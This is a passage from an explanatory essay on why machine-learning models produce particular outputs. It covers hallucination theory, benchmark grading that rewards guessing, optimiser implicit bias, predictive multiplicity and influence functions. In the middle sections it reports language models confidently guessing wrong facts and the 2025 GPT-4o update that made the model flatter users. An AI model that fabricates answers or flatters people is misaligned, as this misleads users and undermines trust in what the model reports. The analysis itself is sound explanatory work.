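The loss function affects the output through $\delta$. The usual loss for language models is log loss. If $\delta$ is not zero, the model could lower its average loss by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the statements it accepts by the same factor. So training only has to remove this one simple kind of error for $\delta$ to be small, even if it doesn't reach the lowest possible loss. There is some evidence that training does this, since OpenAI found GPT-4 well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

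How often the model fails the test depends on what it can learn from the text. Some facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Suppose a model has read ten statements of birthdays, eight about people who come up more than once and two about people who come up only once. A rule that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next statement will be about somebody new as the proportion of statements about people seen exactly once, which here is 2 in 10. The model may remember both of those people, but a text that mentions many people only once probably leaves out many others, whose birthdays the model can only guess.

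Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The full theorem also subtracts a term that depends on the number of training examples, $N$:

$$\frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

This is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.015 for 100 million. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is therefore about 8% in the first case and 18% in the second.

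The model could avoid these errors by outputting "I don't know", but log loss penalises that. If the training text usually gives a date, a model that usually omits it assigns too little probability to the dates in the text. A program that returned answers from a fixed list and otherwise output "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be a poor model of the text. A model that minimised the loss perfectly would match the text exactly and also make no errors, so the loss explains the errors only in combination with a shortage of data.

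The same bound applies to any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time. Citing "next-word prediction" would therefore be too specific, as citing squared error was in Nora's case.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Their theory explains why a model that doesn't know a date often produces a wrong one. It doesn't explain why the model said June rather than July, and it applies only indirectly here because DeepSeek-V3 had gone through further training. Some false answers have causes other than missing facts. The same model said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 correctly counted one by spelling the word out. Kalai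 and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's error to its being a poor model for the task, probably because it receives words in chunks rather than as letters.

The theory also simplifies what a falsehood is. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala has no real notion of truth. If we train a model on Wikipedia, that version counts any statement missing from Wikipedia as a hallucination, even a true one. The 2025 version separates whether a statement is valid from whether it appears in the training text, but it assumes that the text contains no falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues accept that real training text contains some, and they expect these to raise error rates. They also concede that their categories are crude, because a biography with one wrong date and one that is wrong throughout both count simply as errors.

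### When guessing scores better than abstaining

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 0.2 chance of being right then scores 0.2 on average, while abstaining scores 0. If each wrong answer instead costs 3 points, the same guess scores

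$$0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 3 = -2.2,$$

and abstaining is much better. In general, if the penalty is $t/(1-t)$, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above $t$. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 0.75. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 0.2 chance of being right on each of the other 40. On those 40, one model always guesses and the other always says "I don't know", which scores zero. Without a penalty, the guessing model's expected score is 68 and the other model's is 60. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the guessing model's expected score falls to −28 and the other's stays at 60. A developer who picks the model with the highest score will therefore pick the guessing model if there is no penalty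 and the other model if there is.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They recommend that existing tests state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, because a few separate tests for hallucination won't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

The arithmetic shows which behaviour the tests favour, but not that the tests caused it. As with the honeybees, we also need a reason to think that something pushed the models towards the optimum. Developers do compete on published scores, so such pressure is plausible, but we would have to know how much those scores affect how they train models and which ones they release. A better test would be to train the same base model twice, once with a penalty for wrong answers and once without, and compare how often each version abstains.

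Some evidence suggests that the guessing persisted. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that several leading reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still gave overconfident answers. Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning sometimes included a note that it might need to look something up, but it then gave a definite answer anyway. GPT-5-mini's results were more encouraging. Since the developers of these models all face much the same public tests, the way those tests are graded might explain why guessing is common, but it can't explain why one model guesses less than another.

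### A reward for pleasing the user

In reward-based training, a language model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system rates them, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

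OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI says that people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an honest response scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 20% of the total, the honest response scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. If it makes up 40%, the flattering response scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. Only the weighting has changed, and the main reward is still higher for the honest response, but training now pushes the model towards flattery.

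OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and says that each of several changes "may have played a part", including the new thumbs-up reward, changes to how the model used its memory of a user, and fresher data. The rollback undid all of these changes at once, so it is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but much weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward did.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it on its own, so the effect may have come from the combination. If any two of three changes were enough to produce it, removing just one would have made no difference, even though all three contributed. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thinks it risky to use thumbs-up data at all, but this is a general judgement that doesn't measure the reward's effect here.

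OpenAI's account also describes only a tendency. The company had no specific test for flattery before the release, and its report doesn't give the rate of flattering answers before or after the update. Trial users had liked the new version, as one would expect if the update had made the model better at pleasing people.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, also influenced what users saw. OpenAI changed it before the rollback and says that this reduced much of the harm. Somebody who got a flattering reply that Sunday afternoon might have got a more balanced one late that night from the same model, which the rewards had already shaped.

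To find out what the thumbs-up reward did, OpenAI would have to train a version with every part of the update except that reward, much as Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the label, and run the same prompts through both versions many times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the fully updated model praised a bad business plan in 60 of 100 runs, and the version without the reward praised it in 20. The reward would explain why praise was three times as likely. It would not fully explain why a particular person got praise, because the version without the reward might have praised the plan too.

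## How the optimiser and starting point choose among equal fits

A large network usually has far more parameters than the company has past employees, so many different parameter settings can fit every record exactly but give different predictions for someone new. These settings all have the lowest possible loss, so something other than the loss determines which prediction the program returns.

### Four exact fits to one example

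Suppose the company has a record of only one past employee, who averaged 1 year in earlier jobs, had 2 references and stayed for 5 years. The input is (1, 2) and the target is 5. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so its squared error is $(5 - w_1 - 2w_2)^2$. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit the record exactly. A new applicant also averaged 1 year but has no references, so her input is (1, 0) and her predicted stay is $w_1$. That could be any number, because the model still fits the record if $w_2 = (5 - w_1)/2$.

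Gradient descent reaches one particular answer. The slope of the loss is $-2(5 - w_1 - 2w_2)$ for $w_1$ and twice that for $w_2$, so each step changes $w_2$ by twice as much as $w_1$. If both weights start at zero, the slopes are −10 and −20, and a step of size 0.05 takes the weights to (0.5, 1). The slopes are then −5 and −10, so the next step takes the weights to (0.75, 1.5). Each further step halves the remaining distance to (1, 2), which fits the record because 1 + 4 = 5. With these weights, the prediction for the new applicant is 1 year.

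Sign-based descent moves every weight by the same amount, however steep the slope, up if the slope is negative and down if it is positive. Starting from zero, both weights rise together, so they fit the record when $3w = 5$, at (5/3, 5/3). (The steps have to shrink near the end, or the weights will jump back and forth across the fit.) The prediction is now 1.67 years.

If the weights start at (5, 0), the model already predicts 5 for the past employee. The error and both slopes are zero, so neither method moves the weights, and the prediction for the new applicant is 5.

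We could also choose the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Each unit of $w_2$ adds 2 to the past employee's prediction, while each unit of $w_1$ adds only 1, so this fit uses $w_2$ alone. Its weights are (0, 2.5), which give a prediction of 0. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope, reaches the same weights when it starts from zero.

| Fit | Sum of squared weights | Largest weight | Sum of absolute weights | Prediction for (1, 0) |
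|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), gradient descent from zero | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (5/3, 5/3), sign-based descent from zero | 5.56 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| (5, 0), already a fit at the start | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 2.5), smallest absolute sum | 6.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

With the company's cut-off of 3 years, the applicant gets the job only if the weights started at (5, 0). The starting point therefore explains why that program hired her rather than rejecting her. The choice between gradient descent and sign-based descent explains why she got 1 rather than 1.67, but not why she was rejected, because both values are below the cut-off. Gradient descent from zero would still end at (1, 2) if absolute error replaced squared error, because the two slopes would still be in the ratio of one to two.

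Engineers usually draw the starting weights at random. The random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices, determines their values. If gradient descent starts from $(a, b)$, the prediction for the applicant is $1 + 0.8a - 0.4b$. Starting weights between −0.1 and 0.1 change this prediction by at most 0.12, so in this example the company would reject her whichever seed produced them.

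### Choosing a fit with a penalty

Engineers can also choose among fits deliberately through regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. If the penalty is $0.01(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, the total is lowest at about (0.998, 1.996), almost the same point that gradient descent reached from zero without a penalty. With a similarly small penalty on the absolute values of the weights, the minimum is close to (0, 2.5).

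The squared penalty also removes the effect of the starting point. From (5, 0), gradient descent now moves slowly along the line of exact fits towards (1, 2). With a step size of 0.05, the applicant's prediction falls below 3 after about 700 steps, so the company rejects her if it trains any longer. The fit to the past employee hardly changes, but a heavy penalty would change it. He stayed 5 years, and with a penalty coefficient of 5 instead of 0.01, the best weights are (0.5, 1) and the model predicts 2.5 years for him.

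Without a penalty, the optimiser may still favour one fit over the others, a tendency called implicit bias. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, in linear regression with more weights than examples, gradient descent starting with all weights at zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Their own theorem concerns yes-or-no predictions.

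### The widest margin

Suppose the company hires anyone with a score above zero, and some set of weights gives every past success a positive score and every past failure a negative one. Researchers call such data linearly separable. Log loss never reaches zero on these data, because doubling those weights always lowers it. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction affects who gets hired.

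Soudry and colleagues proved that under gradient descent the direction of the weights approaches the one with the widest margin, which keeps the dividing line as far as possible from the nearest training examples. An example with a large score $s$ on the correct side affects the slope of the loss roughly in proportion to $e^{-s}$. If two examples score 1 and 2, the lower-scoring one counts 2.7 times as much. Once the weights are ten times as large, the scores are 10 and 20, and it counts about 22,000 times as much. As the weights keep growing, only the nearest examples end up influencing the direction.

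The theorem assumes a linear model without a constant term, separable data, a small enough fixed step size and a smooth loss that shrinks exponentially as the score rises. Log loss and exponential loss both qualify, so choosing between them doesn't change the final direction. The starting point doesn't change it either, unlike in regression. But a loss that shrinks much more slowly may not lead to the widest margin.

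The approach is also extremely slow. To halve the remaining gap, gradient descent needs roughly the square of the number of steps it has already taken. Suppose the company measures both features relative to the average applicant and has one past success, at (1, 2). The widest-margin direction is then (1, 2), and an applicant at (3, −2) scores below zero and is out. Gradient descent from zero rejects him from the first step. From (5, 0) his score starts at 15, and with a step size of 1 it would take about $10^{34}$ steps to fall below zero. The theorem applies to that program, but it can't explain any decision the company will ever see. (Sign-based descent from zero moves in the direction (1, 1) and accepts him, so the optimiser can change a decision too.)

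Training length also affects the probabilities a program outputs. If the weights triple, a score of 1 becomes 3, and the predicted chance of success rises from 0.73 to 0.95. Soudry and colleagues trained an image-recognition network for 4,000 passes through its data. Between pass 200 and the end, its error rate on images held back from training fell from 11.1% to 8.9%, but its loss on them rose from 0.77 to 1.18. They attribute the rise in loss to the growing weights, which increase the probabilities the network assigns to its remaining wrong answers.

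### Adam and deep networks

Engineers train most large language models with Adam or a close relative of it. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its slope, so weights with steep and shallow slopes move at more similar speeds, somewhat as they do in sign-based descent. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam for two million passes on a small example. The resulting classifier labelled every training example correctly but didn't reach the widest margin, which gradient descent favours.

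In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) extend the theory to deep networks in which multiplying every weight by the same number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. For example, doubling every weight in such a network with three layers makes its output eight times as large. They find that gradient descent with momentum, which averages recent slopes, favours a large margin relative to the sum of squared weights, whereas Adam favours a large margin relative to the largest weight.

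These results assume that the steps shrink quickly enough, that the direction of the weights settles, and that Adam runs without the small constant that normally prevents division by zero. Even then, they show only that the final direction meets the local conditions for a widest margin, so another direction could still have a wider one. Soudry and colleagues had also warned that many solutions in a non-linear network may tie for the widest margin, in which case the margin alone would not determine the output. *Position* (2026) reports some sign of the effect in practice: Lyu and Li saw margins keep growing in image networks after training had fitted the data.

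The solution Adam reaches also depends on the schedule of step sizes. Gronich and Vardi (2026) report in *Watch Your Step* that, in linear networks with more than two layers, Adam with constant steps maximises a margin whose definition depends on the course of the particular training run. They constructed two-example datasets on which changing only the starting weights changes the direction Adam ends up in. A company that trains this way therefore has to cite the starting weights as well as the optimiser to explain an output.

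### How often equally good models disagree

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. One of their examples is an epidemic model with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period of $D$ days. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the early counts determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. The share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% with the ten-day period and less than 5% with the two-day period. When the researchers fitted the model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting value of $D$.

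They also trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in their random seed. Each labelled about 75.9% of a standard test set correctly, but pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 16.0% of the images. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 50.9%. For a larger and more accurate network, the disagreement rates were 6.4% and 25.3%, although those networks shared their early training and differed only in the last stage. The disagreements include images that both networks mislabelled in different ways.

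D'Amour and colleagues compared two programs, again differing only in their seed, that predict kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead. When they shifted the recorded times of day and removed some of the laboratory tests, some of each program's decisions changed, but mostly for different patients or at different times. A patient could therefore lose a warning under one program and keep it under the other.

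Comparing pairs of models can understate how many people are affected by the choice of model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines ambiguity as the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. It defines discrepancy as the largest share whose predictions would change if a single competing model replaced the current one.

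Suppose there are 100 applicants and two yes-or-no features, with 25 applicants in each of the four combinations, and only applicants with exactly one of the features succeed. No linear rule can get all four groups right. Four rules tie for best, each wrong about a different group of 25. Any two of them disagree about 50 applicants, so the discrepancy is 50%. But the four rules together give every applicant conflicting answers, so the ambiguity is 100%.

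In data on 5,380 American defendants, Marx and colleagues compared the best linear model for predicting rearrest with every linear model up to one percentage point less accurate. For 44% of defendants, at least one of these models gave a different prediction from the best model (the ambiguity). The most that any single model differed from the best one was on 17% of defendants (the discrepancy). Across eight datasets, the ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the dataset on violent crime, the ambiguity was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants. For one defendant, the best model predicted rearrest and another predicted no rearrest, although the two had the same error rates and gave the same predictions for almost everybody else.

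These figures count every linear model within the tolerance, whether or not anyone would train it. When the researchers varied only the regularisation penalties across 1,100 ordinary models, the ambiguity was 10% and the discrepancy 7%. These results are closer to the effect a company's choice of regularisation might have.

More recent measurements also depend on what the researchers vary. *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026) examines programs that predict what type of cell a developing cell will become. Twenty-four versions of one method, each with a single setting changed, disagreed on 3.8% of cells. Adding twelve versions of a second method raised the rate to 20.4%. The increase wasn't just due to the larger number of models, since 24 versions drawn from both methods disagreed on 17.3%. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*,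 Singh and Castillo (2026) studied predictions for released prisoners and found that similarly accurate models agreed much more often than they would in the worst case. The company would therefore have to measure the rate for its own program.

### When a new seed changes the decision

Suppose the company trains 100 programs that differ only in their seed, and 60 of them reject a particular applicant while 40 accept her. The company happens to use one that rejects her, trained with seed 17. All 100 programs share the same loss, target and data, so those choices can't explain why this program rejected her when another accepted her. The seed explains the difference only in the very limited sense that another seed, such as 18, would have led to her acceptance, since nothing about the number 17 favours rejecting people.

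The loss can make a difference to her result without explaining it. If switching to absolute error and keeping seed 17 leads to an offer, the loss made a difference, but swapping two records in the training order might have done the same. Similarly, a player's use of his right hand doesn't explain why he rolled a six, even though he might have rolled a two with his left.

To find out whether the loss affects her case, the company should train 100 programs with each loss. If about 60 of each 100 reject her, the loss has no systematic effect on her case, and the change at seed 17 was an accident. The difference-making test is therefore too easy to pass if we apply it to a single pair of training runs, so we should require the change to make a difference across many seeds.

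Design can still explain how likely an output was. If 95 of 100 programs reject her under squared error and only 10 do under absolute error, the loss explains why a rejection was so likely. For the loss to explain the rejection itself, Potochnik requires the causes we cite to make it about as probable as all its causes together do. Those causes include the seed and make the rejection certain, so a probability of 0.95 without the seed is close enough to meet this requirement, but 0.6 is not.

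Log loss rewards accurate probabilities, but limited data may not settle which probability a program should report for an applicant. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes two models that agree on every yes-or-no prediction but estimate one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%.

Checking that the probabilities are calibrated doesn't settle which program is right. Suppose 60% of applicants with references succeed and 20% of those without do, and the two groups are the same size. A program that reports 60% and 20% is calibrated, but so is one that ignores references and gives everybody 40%. The program that uses references has a lower log loss, but two programs that relied on different, equally informative features could have the same loss. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) also notes that calibrated models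 can give conflicting predictions for the same person.

### When every fit agrees

The loss and the data can explain an output much better when all the fits agree on it. Suppose another applicant averaged 2 years in earlier jobs and has 4 references. Her input is twice the past employee's, so every linear model that fits his 5 years, including all four in the table, predicts 10 for her. The explanation needs only his record, the linear form of the model and training that reached an exact fit. Given these, the optimiser, its starting point and the choice between squared and absolute error don't affect the prediction.

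In the rearrest data, the other 56% of defendants got the same prediction from every linear model within a percentage point of the best. This agreement is a strong explanation of each of those defendants' predictions, but it covers only linear models. A network might give a different prediction, just as a second method produced many more conflicts over cells.

A company can also design its system so that the choice of model matters less. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tests a procedure that adjusts competing models until they agree on almost all their predictions. Singh and Castillo instead keep the competing models and give each prisoner the lowest risk that any of them assigns. If a prisoner gets a high rating, every model in the set rated him at least that high, so the choice among them can't explain his high rating.

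## How one prediction can be written in terms of the loss and the data

A squared penalty on the weights can remove the effect of the starting point. It also lets us write any single prediction, once training reaches an optimum, as a sum with one term for each past employee. The slope of the loss determines how much each employee counts. This is the strongest technical case for saying that design explains a particular output, because the loss function appears in the output's formula.

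### Two employees and a penalty

Suppose one past employee averaged 1 year in earlier jobs and stayed for 1, and another averaged 2 years and stayed for 3. The model is again $f(x) = wx$. The company minimises the mean squared error plus half the squared weight:

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-w)^2 + (3-2w)^2\big] + \tfrac12 w^2.$$

At the lowest point of this expression its slope is zero, which gives the optimality condition

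$$w = (1-w) + 2(3-2w).$$

The solution is $w = 7/6$, so an applicant whose earlier jobs averaged 3 years gets a prediction of 3.5.

The right-hand side of the condition has one term for each employee. The first employee stayed 1 year and the model predicts 7/6, so the first term is −1/6. The second stayed 3 years and the model predicts 7/3, so the second term is 2 × 2/3, or 4/3. Multiplying both terms by the applicant's 3 years splits her prediction into −0.5 from the first employee and 4 from the second.

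We can picture each employee as a spring attached to the weight. The further the model's prediction is from an employee's true length of stay, the harder that spring pulls. The penalty pulls the weight towards zero, and the optimum is where all the pulls balance.

Now suppose the company uses mean absolute error and keeps the penalty. The slope of absolute error is 1 or −1 however large the error is, so the second employee pulls with constant strength. That pull and the penalty balance at $w = 1$, where the model fits the first employee exactly and that employee contributes nothing.

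| Loss | Weight | From the first employee | From the second employee | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 7/6 | −0.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Only the loss changed, so the loss accounts for the half-year difference. The loss determines how strongly each miss pulls on the prediction. Under squared error, larger misses pull harder, while under absolute error all misses pull equally. With a cut-off of 3 years, this applicant gets the job under either loss. For an applicant whose earlier jobs averaged 2.8 years, the prediction would be 3.27 years under squared error and 2.8 under absolute error, so whether she got the job would depend on the loss.

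An employee's share can differ from the effect that employee had on the prediction. If we remove the first employee under squared error and leave the rest of the formula unchanged, the prediction rises from 3.5 to 3.6, not to 4. The weight increases, which reduces the model's error on the second employee and therefore reduces that employee's share.

Under absolute error, removing the first employee changes nothing, as a share of zero suggests. But the prediction still depends on exactly how long that employee stayed. If the stay had been 1.2 years instead of 1, the best weight would have been 1.2 and the prediction 3.6. If the second employee had stayed for 3.5 years instead of 3, the prediction would still have been 3. So the sum alone doesn't tell us which facts made a difference. To find out, we have to change something and recalculate.

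### The representer theorem

The same algebra works for any number of examples and any loss with a slope. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights, a prediction at an optimum is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\ell_i'.$$

Here $\ell_i'$ is the slope of the loss at the model's prediction for employee $i$, and $k(x_i, x)$ measures how similar that employee is to the applicant. In the small example, $\lambda$ is 0.5, $n$ is 2 and the similarity is the product of the two job lengths. An employee strongly affects the applicant's prediction only if the loss is steep at the model's prediction for that employee and the employee resembles the applicant.

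Results of this kind are called representer theorems. The classic version covers kernel methods, in which engineers choose the similarity measure before training. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proves a version for the last layer of a neural network, which is a linear model whose inputs are features computed by the earlier layers. The theorem requires a penalty on the last layer's weights and a stationary point, where all the slopes are zero, but it doesn't require the lowest possible loss.

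The formula can't replace training, because its slopes come from the finished model. It describes a balance that must hold when training ends, whatever steps the optimiser took.

For example, Yeh and colleagues studied a network that labelled an antelope as a deer, and found the training images that counted most against the correct label. Many of these images showed an antelope with another animal and were labelled as the other animal. This explanation of the mistake is specific and useful, and the company could offer Nora something similar by naming the past employees whose data lowered her score.

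In a deep network, though, training also produces the similarity measure. The theorem gives the weight of each image, given the features the network has learned, but it doesn't explain why the network learned features that make an antelope look like a deer. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) likewise lists the reliance on the last layer's inputs as a drawback.

Many networks also lack the required penalty, so Yeh and colleagues retrain the last layer with one to imitate the original network's outputs. On one image-recognition network, this took less than a minute, and the new outputs correlated almost perfectly with the original ones. But the slopes in the formula then measure how far the retrained layer's outputs are from the original network's outputs, not how far the network's outputs are from the true labels. The formula no longer includes the loss that the engineers originally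 used, so we can't use these shares to tell what that loss did.

### Estimating the effect of one example

Influence functions address removal directly. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this older statistical technique to modern machine learning. If we remove training example $z$ from a set of $n$, the loss on a test case changes by approximately

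$$\frac{1}{n}\;\nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla L_{z}.$$

Reading from the right, $\nabla L_z$ is the slope of the loss on the removed example with respect to every parameter, so it gives the direction and strength of that example's pull. $H$, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average loss. Where the curvature is high, moving the parameters raises the average loss steeply, and dividing by $H$ makes the estimated shift small. $\nabla L_{\text{test}}$ converts the shift in parameters into a change in the test loss, and $1/n$ is the removed example's share of the average.

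The formula comes from the same optimality condition as before. After an example is removed, the slopes of the remaining examples' losses no longer cancel, so the parameters must move until they do. If the move is small, its size is roughly the slope of the removed example's loss divided by the curvature of the total loss.

To estimate a change in the prediction instead of the loss, we replace the first slope with that of the prediction. In the small example, this slope is 3 for the applicant and the curvature is 6. The slope for the first employee is 1/3, so the estimated effect of removing them is ½ × 3 × 1/6 × 1/3, or about 0.08. The true effect is 0.1. Removing the second employee lowers the prediction by 2, but the estimated fall is only 0.67. This estimate is poor because removing the second employee cuts the curvature from 6 to 2, while the formula keeps it at 6. In a large dataset,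 removing one example usually changes the curvature much less.

Koh and Liang assumed that training had reached the minimum and that the loss was smooth and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits that met these conditions, the estimates closely matched the results of removing examples and retraining. With hinge loss, which has a corner, the estimates were far too large. When they smoothed the corner in the calculation, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of actual retraining.

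Koh and Liang applied the method to a model trained to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. Before training, they deliberately removed most of the children who hadn't returned. This left only four children in the training data, three of whom had returned, and the model then misclassified many other children. They picked one of these mistakes at random and found that each of the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence on it as the next most influential patient. This was hard to see from the model's weights, because 14 of its 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child.

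A model's design can also strongly affect which training data matter to a prediction. Koh and Liang trained a neural network and a kernel method on the same photographs of dogs and fish, and both models correctly labelled the same photograph of a fish. In the kernel method, the influential training images were those that resembled that photograph pixel by pixel. In the network, closeness in pixels mattered much less, and one of the most helpful images was of a dog.

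They also tested influence by altering a single training image too slightly for anyone to see. They then retrained the network's last layer and checked whether it mislabeled a chosen test image that it had labeled correctly before. This worked for 335 of 591 test images.

### Why the estimates fail in deep networks

Engineers usually stop training a large network before the slopes reach zero, and its loss is not shaped like a single bowl. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the classical formula is then undefined, because many parameter settings may fit equally well and the curvature in some directions is zero or negative. The earlier record with only one past employee was a simple case of this. To get an answer, researchers add a positive constant to the curvature, which is called damping.

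That example also shows how the answer can go wrong. Gradient descent from zero reached the weights (1, 2) and predicted 1 year for the applicant with input (1, 0). If we delete the only past employee and train again from zero, there is no data to learn from, so the weights and the prediction stay at zero. If we instead delete the employee and continue training from (1, 2), the weights don't move and the prediction is still 1 year. A damped influence function also estimates no change, because the slope at an exact fit is zero. It therefore estimates the effect of deleting the employee and continuing, but the applicant presumably wants to know what the employee contributed in the first place.

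Early results for networks looked promising. Koh and Liang got a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and true effects for a small network that hadn't finished training, although they measured the true effects by continuing training from the trained parameters. Later, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in very deep and wide ones.

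In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that the largest sources of error in influence estimates were starting from the trained parameters instead of from scratch, damping, and stopping training before the optimum. Treating the change as linear and solving the equations approximately caused much smaller errors. For five networks that classify digits, they removed randomly chosen training images one at a time. The estimates' correlation with the results of retraining ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 when retraining started from scratch, and from −0.28 to 0.51 when it continued from the trained network.

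The estimates agreed much better with a different quantity, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99. This quantity is how much the output would change if we took the finished network and raised its loss on one example, while penalising it for changing its other predictions or moving its parameters. Bae and colleagues call this the proximal Bregman response function, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it for language models. Bae and colleagues argue that it is good enough for jobs such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less useful for explaining an output, because it describes how the finished network would respond to a change and leaves out how training produced the network.

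Influence functions also leave out part of the design. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that they use only the final parameters, so they can't reflect the optimiser's implicit bias or when the network saw an example during training.

### Following the whole training run

A newer approach follows the training run itself instead of assuming that the trained model is at an optimum. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives every training example an adjustable weight, 1 if the example is in the data and 0 if not. It fixes the random seed and the data order, so these weights alone determine the final model. It then applies the chain rule backwards through every training step to get the exact derivative of one output with respect to each weight.

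Researchers test such a method by retraining the model without each of many random subsets of the data and comparing the true losses on a test case with the predicted ones. The score is a rank correlation, so 1 means that the method puts the retrained models in exactly the right order. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. It scored 0.97 on the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, where earlier methods did no better than chance.

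Chen, Golubovic and colleagues repeated the test with more seeds and tried to reduce the computation it needs in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). The exact method needs a separate pass back through training for every prediction, and Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that one pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

| Method | Image classifier, 1% removed | Image classifier, 5% removed | Small language model, 1% removed | Small language model, 5% removed |
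|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, 500 passes for 500 predictions | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Best cheaper method, 100 passes | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The language model's scores cover only its fine-tuning on 2,048 passages, not the earlier training that gave it most of its abilities. MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which small changes to the data have fairly steady effects. Many standard training methods have to be adapted to meet this requirement.

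The random subsets are also an easy test. One per cent of the image data is 500 pictures with little in common, but someone asking about an output often cares about closely related examples. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) describes an artist who wants to know whether a model would have produced a certain image without her work. Answering her question requires removing all her pictures at once, but most methods just add up the effects of removing each one separately.

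Adding up the effects of removing examples one at a time can badly underestimate the effect of removing them together. Suppose both past employees averaged 2 years in earlier jobs and stayed for 3. With squared error and the same penalty, the prediction for the applicant with 3 years is 4. Removing either employee lowers it to 3.6, because the other employee's data still keeps the weight high. The two effects add up to a fall of 0.8, but removing both employees lowers the prediction by 4, to 0.

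Gunn says no existing scheme can predict the effects of deletion to any desired accuracy for real AI systems. His own scheme could in theory do so by including higher-order effects, if the system's output doesn't respond too sharply to changes in the data. So far he has checked that condition only in minimal experiments with a model called microgpt.

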